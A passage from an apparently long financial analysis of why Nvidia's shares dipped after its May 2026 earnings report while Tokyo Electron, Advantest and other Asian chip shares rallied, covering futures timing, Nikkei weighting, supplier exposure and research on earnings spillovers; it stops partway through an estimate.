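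The hyperscalers' accounts support Rodda's view, because they allowed investors to predict a very good quarter for Nvidia without inside knowledge. Capital spending at the four largest hyperscalers came to $130.6 billion in the first three months of 2026, 80% more than a year earlier, according to REX Shares' *NVIDIA Q1 FY27 Earnings* (2026). Nvidia's revenue then rose 85% in its quarter, which ended slightly later.

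This explanation is stronger than most because the evidence for it dates from before the report. The shares had risen 35% since their low in late March, and estimates of what the buy side expected were close to what Nvidia delivered. The $80 billion buyback and higher dividend did not lift the shares either.

But if investors had priced in exactly what Nvidia announced, the shares should have stayed flat rather than fallen. The highest buy-side figure, from Jefferies, was only 0.5% above the forecast. If investors had cut their profit estimates for every future year by 0.5%, the shares should have lost about 0.5%. To explain the 2% fall, we have to assume that investors also became willing to pay less for each dollar of expected profit. The slower growth in the forecast or Bourne's question about 2027 and 2028 could have caused this, but no price or survey from that day shows that either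 did.

### Short of the highest estimates

Joaquim blamed the forecast for failing to reach the upper range of analysts' estimates, as earlier ones often had.

Comparing Nvidia's $91 billion forecast with the highest analyst estimate in Bloomberg's data, $96 billion for the July quarter, is misleading if the analyst was estimating the revenue Nvidia would eventually report, because Nvidia usually exceeds its forecasts. An analyst who expected $96 billion of revenue and the usual 4.7% margin over the forecast would have expected a forecast of about $91.7 billion, less than 1% above the actual one. That analyst had little reason to be disappointed, unless the estimate included sales in China or was a prediction of the forecast itself.

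The highest estimate in a range is also a poor measure of what the market expects, because it may be an error or rest on an assumption that nobody else makes. The buy-side figures are a better guide, and they suggest there was very little disappointment.

### Rival chips

CNA called the after-hours fall a sign that investors believed Nvidia would face tougher competition. Nvidia's shareholders worry about companies such as Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Intel, which sell chips on the open market, and about Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which design their own chips that they can use in place of Nvidia's.

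Almost all of this competition had been reported before Nvidia released its results on 20 May. *The one number that will actually move Nvidia's stock Wednesday night* (Roytburg, 2026) listed Google's sales of access to its own chips, Amazon's Trainium3, Microsoft's Maia 200 and four generations of processors from Meta. It argued that the number to watch was gross margin, which would fall if big customers used these alternatives to demand lower prices. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75.0%, against the 74.5% analysts expected, and forecast 75.0% again, which was mildly good news on the one measure in the report that should reveal price pressure.

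The prices of other chip shares still give the competition story some support. On Wednesday 20 May, hours before Nvidia reported its results, AMD rose 8.1%, Intel rose 7.4% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 4.5%, according to *Semiconductors surge as falling yields and oil prices lift stocks* (2026). Nvidia rose only 1.3%, trailing the index by 3.2 percentage points. It trailed by another 3.1 points the day after. Over the two days, the index gained almost 6% and Nvidia lost 0.5%.

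Investors seem to have been shifting toward other chip companies before the report, and they continued to do so afterward. They may have expected rivals to take some of Nvidia's business. An equally plausible and simpler explanation is that investors betting on AI saw more room for gains in companies whose profits had only recently begun to surge. Demand for general-purpose processors was also rising, which helped AMD and Intel without necessarily reducing Nvidia's sales.

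### Huang's remark about China

After the results, Jensen Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips (eWeek, *Jensen Huang*, 2026). Two days before the results, he had told Bloomberg TV that he thought the market would open over time.

The remark could have mattered even though the forecast already left China out. Some investors had hoped for good news on the H200 chip. The US government had cleared it for sale to about ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was holding back purchases. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, told Kiplinger before the report that Huang's language on China was the biggest variable for the shares. Nvidia has said China could be worth $50 billion a year, according to King. Before the report, the stock market valued Nvidia at nearly $15 for each dollar of revenue expected that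 year. At that rate, if investors had lowered their estimate of Nvidia's chance of winning back the Chinese business by 13 percentage points, the company's value would have fallen by about $96 billion.

The size of the fall does not rule out this explanation, but the timing counts against it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026) reported Huang's comments at 2:30 a.m. on Thursday, and three hours later the shares were up in early trading. They fell only after the market opened. Large funds do most of their trading in the regular session, though, so they may have reacted to the comments then.

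### Oil prices and bond yields

The fall in Nvidia's shares on Thursday morning coincided with bad news for the whole market. Reuters reported that Iran's Supreme Leader wanted the country's enriched uranium to stay in Iran, which made a peace agreement with the US look less likely. Oil prices and US government bond yields jumped. The 10-year yield neared 4.63%, up from 4.57% the evening before. Higher yields make profits that are years away worth less today, and can make it more expensive for companies to borrow to build data centers.

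Officials then disputed the Reuters report, and soon after midday other reports suggested that the US and Iran might announce a final draft agreement within hours. According to *Stocks navigate choppy session as oil prices swing*, oil ended the day 2.0% lower and the 10-year yield settled at 4.59%, up only 0.01 percentage points.

This reversal allows a rough test of why Nvidia's shares fell. The pressure from oil and yields began in the morning and had largely eased by the close, so shares that fell because of it should have recovered.

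| | At 10:25 a.m. | At the close |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | +0.2% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −0.2% | +1.3% |
| Nvidia | −2.0% | −1.8% |

The chip index regained 1.5 percentage points and Nvidia regained 0.2. Oil prices and bond yields probably helped start the morning's slide, since the chip index had also lost an earlier gain of more than 1% by 10:25. But they cannot explain why Nvidia's shares were still down after oil and yields had reversed.

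### What the evidence favors

AP also suggested that investors were locking in profits after Nvidia's shares had risen nearly 70% in a year. If investors had been doing this across the sector, other chip shares should have suffered more, because most had risen further in 2026. In Bank of America's May survey, a record 73% of fund managers considered owning chip shares the most crowded trade in the market, according to *AI Trade Faces Make-Or-Break Moment* (2026). The chip index nevertheless rose, so there was no general rush to take profits.

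The evidence best supports the view that Nvidia's share price already reflected a forecast of about $91 billion, which explains why a figure nearly 5% above the consensus did not raise it. On this view, oil and yields were not the main cause of the closing loss, and the $96 billion estimate seems to be a distraction.

The remaining 2% could reflect worry about rival chips, lost hopes for China, slower forecast growth or a preference for newer AI favorites. Each would produce a modest fall in Nvidia's shares on a day when other chip companies gained, so one closing price is not enough to distinguish between them. The fall may also have been ordinary variation, since Nvidia's shares often move by 2%.

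### The next few sessions

Nvidia's shares kept slipping for about a week. The US market was closed on Monday 25 May for Memorial Day.

| Date (2026) | Closing price | Change on the day | Change since 20 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | $219.51 | −1.8% | −1.8% |
| 22 May | $215.33 | −1.9% | −3.6% |
| 26 May | $214.86 | −0.2% | −3.9% |
| 27 May | $212.60 | −1.1% | −4.9% |
| 28 May | $214.25 | +0.8% | −4.1% |
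| 29 May | $211.14 | −1.5% | −5.5% |
| 1 June | $224.36 | +6.3% | +0.4% |

Nvidia's shares fell slightly more on 22 May than on the day after the report, while the S&P 500 rose by about 0.4%. Some large investors may have taken more than a day to act on the results. By the close on 28 May, five sessions after the report, Nvidia was down 4.1%, while the S&P 500 had gained 1.8% and reached a record. The simple market-adjusted loss had grown to about 6%, three times that of the first day. But chance also produces larger moves over five days. Nvidia's typical daily move of 2.4% implies a typical move of about 5.4% over five sessions.

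Other chip shares kept rising without Nvidia. On 26 May the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index jumped 5.5%, as Briefing.com reported in *Semiconductors and falling oil prices fuel fresh record highs* (2026). Nvidia lost 0.2%. The gap of almost six percentage points was wider than on 21 May, and this time Nvidia had published nothing. Micron, which makes memory chips, rose 19% that day after UBS tripled its price target to $1,625. Part of the reason for the gap may be that Nvidia buys memory for its own products, so the shortage that benefited Micron raised Nvidia's costs. Chip shares gave back some of their gains the next day, according to *Dow hits fresh record as falling oil offsets semiconductor weakness* (2026), and Nvidia fell with them.

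Nvidia's shares rose 6.3% on 1 June, which took them back above their price before the earnings report. Four days later they fell 6.2% in a single session. Both moves were more than three times as large as the reaction to the report itself.

By 18 June, 20 trading days after the report, the shares were 5.6% below their earlier level in StatMuse's dividend-adjusted prices. E*TRADE had found the same pattern after six of the previous seven reports, but a share that typically moves 2.4% a day will typically move about 11% over 20 days by chance.

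## The rise in Tokyo Electron, Advantest and other Asian technology shares

Tokyo Electron's shares closed 5.9% higher on Thursday 21 May, and Advantest's closed 4.4% higher. Trading in Tokyo ended seven hours before the start of the New York session in which Nvidia's shares fell. Both Japanese companies make equipment for the chip industry. Nvidia is Advantest's largest known customer, but Tokyo Electron benefits from Nvidia's success only when other companies decide to expand their factories. Several shares with looser ties to Nvidia rose more than either, and SoftBank, an investment company, contributed the most to the rise in Japan's main share index.

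### Advantest and the testing of AI chips

A tester feeds electrical signals into a chip and checks the response. Manufacturers test chips on the wafer, the silicon disc that holds many of them, and again after each chip is packaged. Advantest makes testers for processors and memory, and the handlers that move chips in and out of the testers.

AI has raised demand for testers because manufacturers are making more AI chips and each one is more complex and needs more checking. An accelerator is also packaged with stacks of expensive memory, so a fault that goes unnoticed until the end can waste good parts. In *FY2025 (Period Ended March 31st, 2026)* (2026), the notes to its April results, Advantest estimated that the market for testers of "systems-on-a-chip", which include AI accelerators, grew by about 68% in 2025 to $6.9 billion. It put its own share of that market at 66%.

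The clearest evidence of the link to Nvidia is in Advantest's *Annual Securities Report and Business Report* (2026), which gives the percentage of total sales from each customer that accounts for 10% or more.

| Customer | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | below 10% | 20.2% |
| TSMC | 12.3% | 11.1% |
| Samsung Electronics | 10.6% | below 10% |
| Five largest customers together | about 48% | about 50% |

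Nvidia spent ¥228.3 billion with Advantest in the year to March 2026. The year before, it accounted for less than 10% of Advantest's sales, or less than ¥78 billion. Its purchases therefore grew by at least ¥150 billion, at least 43% of the growth in Advantest's total sales. Some of that increase may have come from Nvidia buying testers that its contractors used to buy themselves.

Nvidia buys testers even though it outsources its manufacturing. Advantest sold only ¥44.5 billion of products and services in the Americas, far less than Nvidia alone spent, so most of Nvidia's testers probably went to the Asian contractors that manufacture and test its chips.

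Advantest also gets business from Nvidia indirectly, through those contractors' own purchases. Advantest said its sales to Taiwan grew mainly because several US chip designers had tightened their quality requirements. That led to more orders from foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and from packaging and testing specialists. TSMC, the largest foundry, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, so some of its 11.1% is probably for Nvidia's products too, and the 20.2% is best read as a minimum.

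Advantest did not file this table until 26 June, so traders did not have it on 21 May, but they did know about the relationship. The South Korean newspaper Money Today described Nvidia as a major customer of Advantest in its market report that day.

Even so, a good quarter at Nvidia does not always mean a good one at Advantest. Testers last for years, so a manufacturer needs more of them only when it has more testing to do. Suppose it needs 100 testers for its current output, and output grows by 20% one year and 10% the next. Leaving replacements aside, it buys 20 testers in the first year and 12 in the second, a 40% drop even though its output is still growing.

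Advantest warns investors that the timing and scale of the chip industry's capital spending often differ from plans, and that changes at a few large customers can quickly affect its results.

The amounts are also small for Nvidia. At ¥150 to the dollar, Advantest's average rate for the year, ¥228.3 billion is about $1.5 billion. Nvidia's revenue in its last fiscal year was about $216 billion, so the testers cost it roughly 0.7% of revenue. Nvidia could double or halve its orders with little effect on the figures it published on 20 May.

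### Tokyo Electron and the factories that make the chips

Chipmakers use Tokyo Electron's machines earlier in the process, to build up the circuits on a wafer layer by layer. Its coater/developers apply a light-sensitive film to the wafer, then develop the film after another company's machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Other Tokyo Electron machines etch away material, deposit new layers or clean the surface. The company has 91% of the world market for coater/developers and 23% of the market for dry etching equipment, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), written at Tokyo Electron's request.

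Nvidia's suppliers use these machines, rather than Nvidia itself. When Nvidia sells more accelerators, it orders more processors from TSMC and more memory from companies such as SK Hynix. Those suppliers need new machines only if their existing ones cannot fill the orders. The machines take three to four months to deliver, so an order placed after Nvidia's May report would have brought in little revenue before the autumn.

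Envalith's profile of Tokyo Electron lists Samsung and TSMC among the company's major customers. Samsung's purchases came to ¥286.8 billion in the year to March 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Tokyo Electron Limited (FRA:TKY)*. That was 11.8% of the ¥2,431.6 billion in total sales reported in Tokyo Electron's annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2025). Samsung makes memory and processors for phones, computers and many other products, so only part of that spending is related to AI.

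Toshiki Kawai, Tokyo Electron's chief executive, credited AI for much of that year's business. In AllMind AI's transcript, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, he attributed the sales to sharply higher investment in advanced processors for AI servers and in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator. He also mentioned Chinese customers who had bought earlier than planned.

The share of Tokyo Electron's revenue that depends on AI is harder to determine. *Tokyo Electron* (2026), published by the anonymous research site jpstock-reports, put AI equipment at about 40% of forecast sales for the year to March 2026. That estimate is plausible but deserves much less weight than Advantest's customer table. China accounted for 34.1% of Tokyo Electron's sales that year, and Nvidia's forecast assumed no data center computing revenue from China.

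Tokyo Electron's and Advantest's sales seem only loosely connected to Nvidia's, at least over a single year. Nvidia's revenue grew by about two-thirds in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. In the year to March, Tokyo Electron's sales grew by 0.5% and its operating profit fell by 10.4%, while Advantest's sales grew by 44.7%.

| Year to March 2026 | Advantest | Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
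| Sales | ¥1,128.6 billion | ¥2,443.5 billion |
| Sales growth | 44.7% | 0.5% |
| Operating profit as a share of sales | 44.2% | 25.6% |
| Main route from Nvidia's sales | Purchases by Nvidia and its contractors | Factory expansion by chip and memory manufacturers |

At its briefing on 30 April, Tokyo Electron said customers were asking for more machines and earlier deliveries because of demand for AI servers. It forecast sales of ¥1,570 billion for the six months to September, 33.1% more than a year earlier, and expected the following six months to be stronger still. Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) records the company's forecast that chipmakers worldwide would spend $150 billion to $170 billion a year on wafer-processing equipment in 2026 and 2027. That would be over 20% more than in 2025.

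Three days before that briefing, Advantest had forecast that its sales would grow by about 26% in the year to March 2027, mainly because of AI. Both companies had therefore updated investors on orders about three weeks before Nvidia reported. Nvidia's results could justify a higher price for either share only if they pointed to more orders than these forecasts implied, or showed that the same growth was likely to last longer.

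### Closing prices in Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei

Many reports of the rally give mid-session prices, some of which changed considerably by the close. During the session, the website Trading Economics reported the bank Mitsubishi UFJ up 3.6% and SoftBank up over 16%. Mitsubishi UFJ closed up only 1.2%, according to RTTNews' *Japan Shares May Extend Thursday's Gains* (2026), and SoftBank closed up 19.85%.

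The closing changes in the table come mainly from the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) and *Japanese Stocks Surge as SoftBank Jumps 20%* (Samonte, 2026).

| Company | Main business | Change on 21 May |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Group | Investments, including OpenAI and the chip designer Arm | +19.85% |
| Ibiden | Bases on which processors are mounted | +14.3% |
| SK Hynix | Memory, including high-bandwidth memory for Nvidia | +11.2% |
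| Samsung Electronics | Memory, processors and consumer electronics | +8.5% |
| Renesas | Chips for cars, factories and power supplies | +8.2% or +11.0% |
| Kioxia | Flash memory | +7.9% |
| Tokyo Electron | Machines for making chips | +5.9% |
| Fujikura | Cables and optical fiber | +4.8% |
| Advantest | Machines for testing chips | +4.4% |
| TSMC | Manufacturing chips, including Nvidia's | just over +2% |

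Renesas rose 8.2%, according to Exame. An automated item on Trading Economics put the gain at 11.0%, but it also put the Nikkei 225's close almost 100 points too high. By either figure, Renesas rose more than Tokyo Electron or Advantest.

The size of the gains did not match how closely each company is tied to Nvidia. TSMC makes Nvidia's most important chips, but its shares rose the least of any in the table and lagged Taiwan's main index, which gained 3.37%. Advantest had the second-smallest gain, although a fifth of its sales went to Nvidia. SK Hynix's gain fits its ties to Nvidia better, since Nvidia uses its memory in the products that produced the record revenue.

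Nvidia's report may still have mattered to these shares. Investors may have already priced in more good news at TSMC and Advantest than elsewhere, and some of the other companies had news of their own. Samsung had reached a provisional pay deal that averted a strike, and OpenAI, in which SoftBank had invested more than $30 billion, was reportedly preparing to go public. But sales to Nvidia do not easily explain the whole table, because the companies with the clearest sales to it rose so little.

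Several shares outside the chip industry also rose. Panasonic gained 6.7%, more than Tokyo Electron, and the bank Mizuho gained 4.6%, slightly more than Advantest. Toyota rose 1.2%, while Sony fell 1.4%. But Shanghai's main index fell 2.0% and Hong Kong's fell 1.0%, both after rising early in the session, Money Today reported.

Tokyo Electron and Advantest had made larger gains two weeks earlier, on a day when Nvidia published no results. *Nikkei Hits Fresh Record High on Tech Rally* (Samonte, 2026) reports that Tokyo Electron rose 9% and Advantest 6.8% on 7 May. Disco, which makes machines for cutting and grinding wafers, and Lasertec, which makes inspection equipment, also made big gains. Japan's market was catching up after a holiday with several days of gains abroad, so the comparison with an ordinary session is imperfect, but it does show that gains of 4% to 6% were well within these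 shares' recent range.

### How the Nikkei gained 1,880 points

The Nikkei 225 rose 1,879.73 points, or 3.14%, to 61,684.14 on Thursday. It had fallen for the previous five sessions, losing 3,468 points (5.5%) since its record close on 13 May, and it recovered a little over half of that loss. Even at its lowest point of the day, the index was 0.8% above Wednesday's close.

The rise was the 11th largest on record in points, according to the index publisher's ranking (Nikkei, 2026). It was less exceptional in percentage terms, because a point is a smaller percentage of the index when the index is high. Of the 20 largest gains in the ranking, which runs to early June 2026, 13 came in 2026. By comparison, a rise of 2,677 points on 2 October 1990 was a gain of 13%.

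The way Nikkei calculates the index matters more. It adds up the share prices of 225 companies, after adjustments that mainly allow for share splits, and divides the total by a number called the divisor:

index = sum of adjusted share prices ÷ divisor

A company's influence on the index therefore depends on its adjusted share price, not its total market value. If a company with an adjusted price of ¥10,000 and another with an adjusted price of ¥1,000 both rise by 5%, the first adds ¥500 to the sum and the second adds ¥50. The first moves the index ten times as much, even if the second is a far larger company.

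The number of points that a company adds can also be written in terms of its weight, which is its adjusted price as a share of the total:

points added = previous close × weight × percentage change

SoftBank alone added just over 800 points on 21 May. The previous close was 59,804.41, so a contribution of 800 points implies a weight of:

800 ÷ (59,804 × 0.1985) ≈ 6.7%

A company that makes up less than 7% of the index accounted for more than two-fifths of the index's gain. Four companies, including SoftBank, together added nearly 1,500 points.

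| | Points added | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | just over 800 | about 43% |
| Three other companies | nearly 700 | about 36% |
| Remaining 221 companies | about 400 | about 21% |
| Nikkei 225 | 1,880 | 100% |

If SoftBank's shares had not moved, the index would have gained about 1,080 points:

1,080 ÷ 59,804 ≈ 1.8%

That is still a good daily gain, but little more than half the headline figure. If all four companies' share prices had not changed, the rise would have been about 0.7%.

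The Topix, a broader index of Japanese shares, is a useful check on the Nikkei because it weights companies by the market value of their freely traded shares. It rose 1.64%, close to what the Nikkei would have gained without SoftBank. Reuters' *Japan's Nikkei rallies on fresh optimism over AI, Iran peace talks* (2026) reports that 140 Nikkei members rose and 85, almost four in ten, fell on a day when the index had its largest percentage gain in two weeks.

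The two chip-equipment makers' gains also look larger against the Topix than against the Nikkei. Tokyo Electron outperformed the Nikkei by 2.8 percentage points and the Topix by 4.3, while Advantest outperformed them by 1.2 and 2.7 points. The Topix is the better benchmark because both companies are among the Nikkei's most heavily weighted members, so their own gains lift that index, and SoftBank's jump lifted it further. These gaps are the stock's gain minus the index's, and adjusting for a beta above 1 would make them smaller.

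### The following day

On Friday 22 May, the Nikkei rose another 1,654.93 points, or 2.68%, to a record close of 63,339.07. Traders in Tokyo bought AI and chip shares even though Nvidia's shares had already fallen 1.8% in New York. Jiji Press' *Nikkei Average Ends at Record High on High-Tech Popularity* (2026) linked the buying to the rise in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which had gained 1.3%.

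SoftBank was again among the leaders, gaining 11.2%, according to Trading Economics' *The Nikkei 225 Index Closes 2.77% Higher* (2026). Its shares rose 33% over the two days.

Part of Friday's rise may have come from buying delayed from Thursday. The Tokyo exchange limits how far a share can move in one day, and SoftBank had reached its limit on Thursday, so some investors who wanted to buy at that price probably had to wait. By the weight calculated above, SoftBank added about 540 of Friday's 1,655 points. Without SoftBank, the Nikkei would have gained about 1.8%, the same as on Thursday.

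The rest of the market again did less well. The Topix rose 1%, and nearly 40% of the shares in the exchange's top section fell. Taiyo Yuden, which makes electronic components, gained 13.5%, and the cable maker Sumitomo Electric gained 10.2%. Property shares fell because higher long-term interest rates hurt businesses with large debts, and construction shares fell on fears about the cost of materials. Jiji Press reported concern that investors were putting too much of their money into AI shares.

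The Nikkei gained another 1,819 points on Monday 25 May, bringing its three-session rise to 9%. By the end of that week it was 10.9% above its 20 May close, while Nvidia's shares had fallen 5.5% over the same period.

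## How much of the Asian rally came from Nvidia

Nvidia's report probably accounted for roughly a tenth to a third of the gains in Tokyo Electron and Advantest on 21 May. Some commentators described the day as a sympathy rally, in which good news from one company lifts the shares of others. The main evidence against a larger figure is that traders had probably pushed Japanese stock futures up by about 3% before Nvidia published its report.

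### The order of events

Nvidia (2026) released its results at 4:20 p.m. in New York and had scheduled its call with analysts for 5 p.m. Tokyo is 13 hours ahead of New York in summer.

| New York time | Tokyo time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 2:30 a.m. | Wed 3:30 p.m. | Tokyo closes after a fifth daily fall |
| Wed 9:30 a.m. | Wed 10:30 p.m. | New York opens |
| Wed 4:00 p.m. | Thu 5:00 a.m. | New York closes, with the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index up 4.5% |
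| Wed 4:20 p.m. | Thu 5:20 a.m. | Nvidia publishes its results and forecast |
| Wed 5:00 p.m. | Thu 6:00 a.m. | Nvidia's call begins; Osaka's overnight futures session ends |
| Wed 8:00 p.m. | Thu 9:00 a.m. | Nasdaq's after-hours session ends; Tokyo opens |
| Thu 2:30 a.m. | Thu 3:30 p.m. | Tokyo closes, with the Nikkei 225 up 3.14% |

Nikkei futures are contracts whose value depends on the future level of the index. They trade in Osaka and Chicago for most of the night, so their price shows what traders think Japanese shares are worth while the Tokyo exchange is closed. Before Tokyo opened on Thursday, the Chicago futures were up about 1,825 points, or 3.05% of the index's previous close. The Nikkei closed up 1,880 points that day.

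The Chicago exchange sets an official price for these futures once a day. According to CME Group's *Nikkei 225*, it is an average of trades in the 30 seconds before 3 p.m. in Chicago, or 4 p.m. in New York. Japanese market reports usually quote this price. If the 1,825 points refer to it, the entire rise came at least 20 minutes before Nvidia's release. In that case, everything afterwards, including the results, the call and a full day of trading in Tokyo, added a net 55 points, or 3% of the Nikkei's gain.

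The 55 points are approximate. Futures rarely trade at the same level as the index, and Chicago has one Nikkei contract priced in yen and another in dollars. If the 1,825 points came from a price later in the morning, they would also include some of the reaction to Nvidia. The closing price of Osaka's overnight session also includes some of that reaction, because traders there had 40 minutes to respond to the results.

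SoftBank's gain makes it even less likely that Nvidia had a large effect on the index. SoftBank added just over 800 points to the Nikkei, largely because of the report that OpenAI was preparing to go public. If futures traders knew about that report by 5 a.m. in Tokyo, the 1,825-point gain that futures implied already reflected it, so less of that gain can be due to Nvidia. If they did not, SoftBank's gain came on top of the 1,825 points, and the other 224 companies must have given back about 745 of them.

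The Nikkei's low on Thursday was only 0.8% above Wednesday's close, even though futures were up 3%. The low probably came in the first few minutes. When a share has far more buyers than sellers, the Tokyo exchange delays its first trade and raises the quoted price in steps, so the index takes time to catch up.

Nvidia's results could still have mattered to the rally even though futures showed little net change after the release. Traders who bought futures on Wednesday expected good results, and a bad report would probably have wiped out some of the rise. In that sense the rally depended on Nvidia. But commentators who speak of a sympathy rally usually mean that the results gave investors a new reason to buy, and there is little sign of that in futures for the market as a whole.

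### The other reasons to buy

US chip shares had the most direct influence on Tokyo Electron and Advantest. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had gained 4.5% while Tokyo was closed, so Japanese chip shares would probably have risen on Thursday even without Nvidia's report.

Hopes for peace with Iran lifted a much wider range of shares. President Trump said on Wednesday that talks were in their final stages, which raised the prospect of tankers returning to the Strait of Hormuz. US crude oil fell 5.66% to $98.26 a barrel, according to RTTNews' *Japanese Market Sharply Higher* (2026), and the main US indexes rose between 1.1% and 1.5%. Japan imports nearly all its oil, so cheaper oil helps most of its companies. Trump's remark also eased the rise in US bond yields that had been hurting shares. These developments explain Thursday's gains in Toyota and the big Japanese banks better than Nvidia's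 results do.

Samsung's provisional pay deal also mattered to both Japanese equipment makers, which sell to Samsung, because a strike might have delayed the installation of new machines. But the deal does not explain every gain in the sector. Kioxia's shares rose to a record, even though it competes with Samsung in flash memory and might have benefited from a strike that cut Samsung's output.

OpenAI's planned listing mainly affected SoftBank. It could also have helped chip-equipment makers a little, because the listing would give OpenAI more money to spend on computing.

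The Nikkei had also fallen for five sessions, and many investors buy after a run of losses, but this should not count as a separate cause of equal weight. Earlier losses had already made shares cheaper on Wednesday, and the Nikkei still fell that day, so investors needed some other reason to return on Thursday.

Japan's own economic news was mixed. Exports grew 14.8% in the year to April, well above the 9.3% economists expected, while machinery orders fell more than forecast in March.

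News outlets weighed these causes differently. When RTTNews published its account at 10:44 a.m. in Tokyo, more than five hours after Nvidia's release, the Nikkei was up 3.47%. RTTNews attributed the rise to Iran and Wall Street and did not mention Nvidia. According to Money Today, the Nikkei newspaper pointed to the rise in US chip shares, Trump's remark, calmer bond yields and the suspension of the Samsung strike. News On Japan, citing the broadcaster TBS, listed Iran and OpenAI first, then named Nvidia as the reason AI and chip shares rose.

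dpa-AFX's *Kursgewinne* gave Nvidia more credit. It quoted Hebe Chen, an analyst at the broker Vantage Global Prime, who attributed a marked recovery in Asian technology shares to Nvidia's good figures. It also said the results had driven SK Hynix's gain of more than 11%. However, South Korea's main index, the Kospi, rose 8.4% that day, so SK Hynix beat its home market by only about three percentage points. Even that comparison is imperfect, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both large enough to move the Kospi.

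None of these accounts is strong evidence of what caused the rally, because reporters have to explain a market move within hours and choose from the day's biggest stories. Still, Japan's leading business newspaper explained the day largely without Nvidia, which a reader who saw only headlines about the company would not have guessed.

### How suppliers can rise when Nvidia falls

Nvidia's shares were down slightly while investors in Tokyo bought shares in its suppliers. Nvidia's stock had slipped in after-hours trading and was still down 0.49% on Tradegate, a German exchange, about 45 minutes after Tokyo closed. A report can be good for a company's suppliers even if it is bad for the company itself.

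Nvidia's profit depends on how much customers spend on AI hardware and on how much of that spending Nvidia keeps. For small changes, the two effects roughly add up:

change in Nvidia's expected profit ≈ change in expected AI spending + change in the part Nvidia keeps

Suppose investors read the report and raise their forecast of AI spending by 3%, but also expect rival chips and costlier memory to reduce the part of that spending Nvidia keeps as profit by 5%. Nvidia's expected profit then falls by about 2%. An equipment maker that gets half its sales from AI and sells to the manufacturers of every kind of AI chip would see its expected sales rise by half of 3%, or 1.5%. It loses nothing if a customer switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's, because manufacturers still need equipment to make and test Google's chips.

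Another possible explanation is that investors in Japanese equipment makers may have expected less than Nvidia's investors, who had been hoping for a forecast of $90 billion or more. The same $91 billion could then have pleased the first group and disappointed the second. This explanation is less convincing, because many large funds own both kinds of shares and had seen the same estimates.

A weakness of the explanation is that it can fit almost any combination of price moves. If suppliers rise and Nvidia falls, one can say that demand improved and Nvidia's position worsened. To test the explanation, we need an outcome it rules out. If investors had raised their expectations for overall AI spending, TSMC should have been among the clearest winners, since it makes advanced chips for Nvidia and many of its rivals. Instead, its shares lagged the Taiwanese market.

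The reaction to Nvidia's next report, in August, was much closer to a textbook sympathy rally. Within about two hours of the release, Nvidia's shares were up 4.5% in after-hours trading, according to Wallstreetcn's *纳指期货盘初涨约1%，英伟达业绩带动AI概念股盘后走高*. SK Hynix's US-traded shares were up 4.4%, Micron 4% and TSMC 1.7%. In May, by contrast, the suppliers rose while Nvidia fell slightly, and chip shares had already risen sharply the day before.

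### What research has found about spillovers

George Foster's *Intra-Industry Information Transfers Associated with Earnings Releases* (1981) found that when a company published its earnings, the shares of other companies in its industry tended to move in the same direction as its own. The effect was stronger among companies that earned most of their revenue from the same line of business. By that standard, Nvidia's results are more likely to move AMD's shares than those of a company that makes wafer-cleaning machines.

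Lauren Cohen and Andrea Frazzini studied suppliers directly in *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* (2008). US companies have to disclose customers behind more than 10% of their sales, so the two economists could link thousands of suppliers to their main customers between 1980 and 2004. Each month they ranked suppliers by their customers' share returns the month before. Buying the suppliers whose customers had done best, and betting against those whose customers had done worst, earned more than 1.5% a month after adjusting for common risks. Investors had evidently been slow to notice news about customers.

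One example is Coastcast, which made golf club heads and got about half its sales from Callaway. Callaway's shares fell by about 30% in June 2001 after the company cut its forecasts, but Coastcast's barely moved for about two months.

These results do not fit the events of May 2026 very well. Cohen and Frazzini measured news about a customer by the change in its share price. Nvidia's share price fell, so by that measure its suppliers had received mildly bad news. The study also suggests that investors respond to such links too slowly, but a sympathy rally on 21 May would have required a strong response within hours. However, investors follow Nvidia far more closely than they followed Callaway, so they may be quicker to connect it with its suppliers.

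*Warp speed price moves* (2026) looks at companies that had not reported earnings and compares their one-minute returns just after another company's report with those on ordinary days. Sudden price jumps were more likely after the other company's report, particularly within the same industry and when after-hours trading was heavy. But the effect was far smaller than on the company that had reported.

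That last result is hard to reconcile with a rally caused mainly by Nvidia. Nvidia's shares fell by less than 2% while Tokyo Electron's gained 5.9%, so the spillover would have had to be about three times the direct effect and in the opposite direction. Nvidia is an unusual company and may not follow the average pattern, but a headline is not enough evidence to explain a gap that large.

*CrossAlpha* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look for links between companies in different markets, uses Nvidia's February 2024 report as a case. It treats makers of chip equipment, memory and servers as the companies most likely to move with Nvidia, and Nintendo as one that should not, even though games consoles also use advanced chips. Nintendo's shares returned 2.83 percentage points less than the market from one day's open to the next. One company's return on one day is weak evidence, and it does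 not show how much equipment makers gained.

A similar split appeared in Tokyo on 21 May. RTTNews reported that at 10:44 a.m. Nintendo was down almost 3%, while Disco was up almost 7% and Lasertec almost 8%. Investors were favoring chip companies over games companies, but the split would look the same whether they were reacting to Nvidia or to Wednesday's rise in US chip shares.

### An estimate for Tokyo Electron and Advantest

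Two rough calculations give a range for Nvidia's contribution. The first takes each share's gain and subtracts what investors already had reason to expect. The second estimates how much extra business Nvidia's forecast implied.

For the first calculation, we assume that a Japanese equipment maker normally rises by half to all of the previous night's gain in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. The index's 4.5% gain then predicts a rise of about 2.3% to 4.5%. Oil and bond yields need no separate adjustment because they had already helped lift the index. This leaves 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points of Tokyo Electron's gain unexplained, and zero to 2.1 points of Advantest's.

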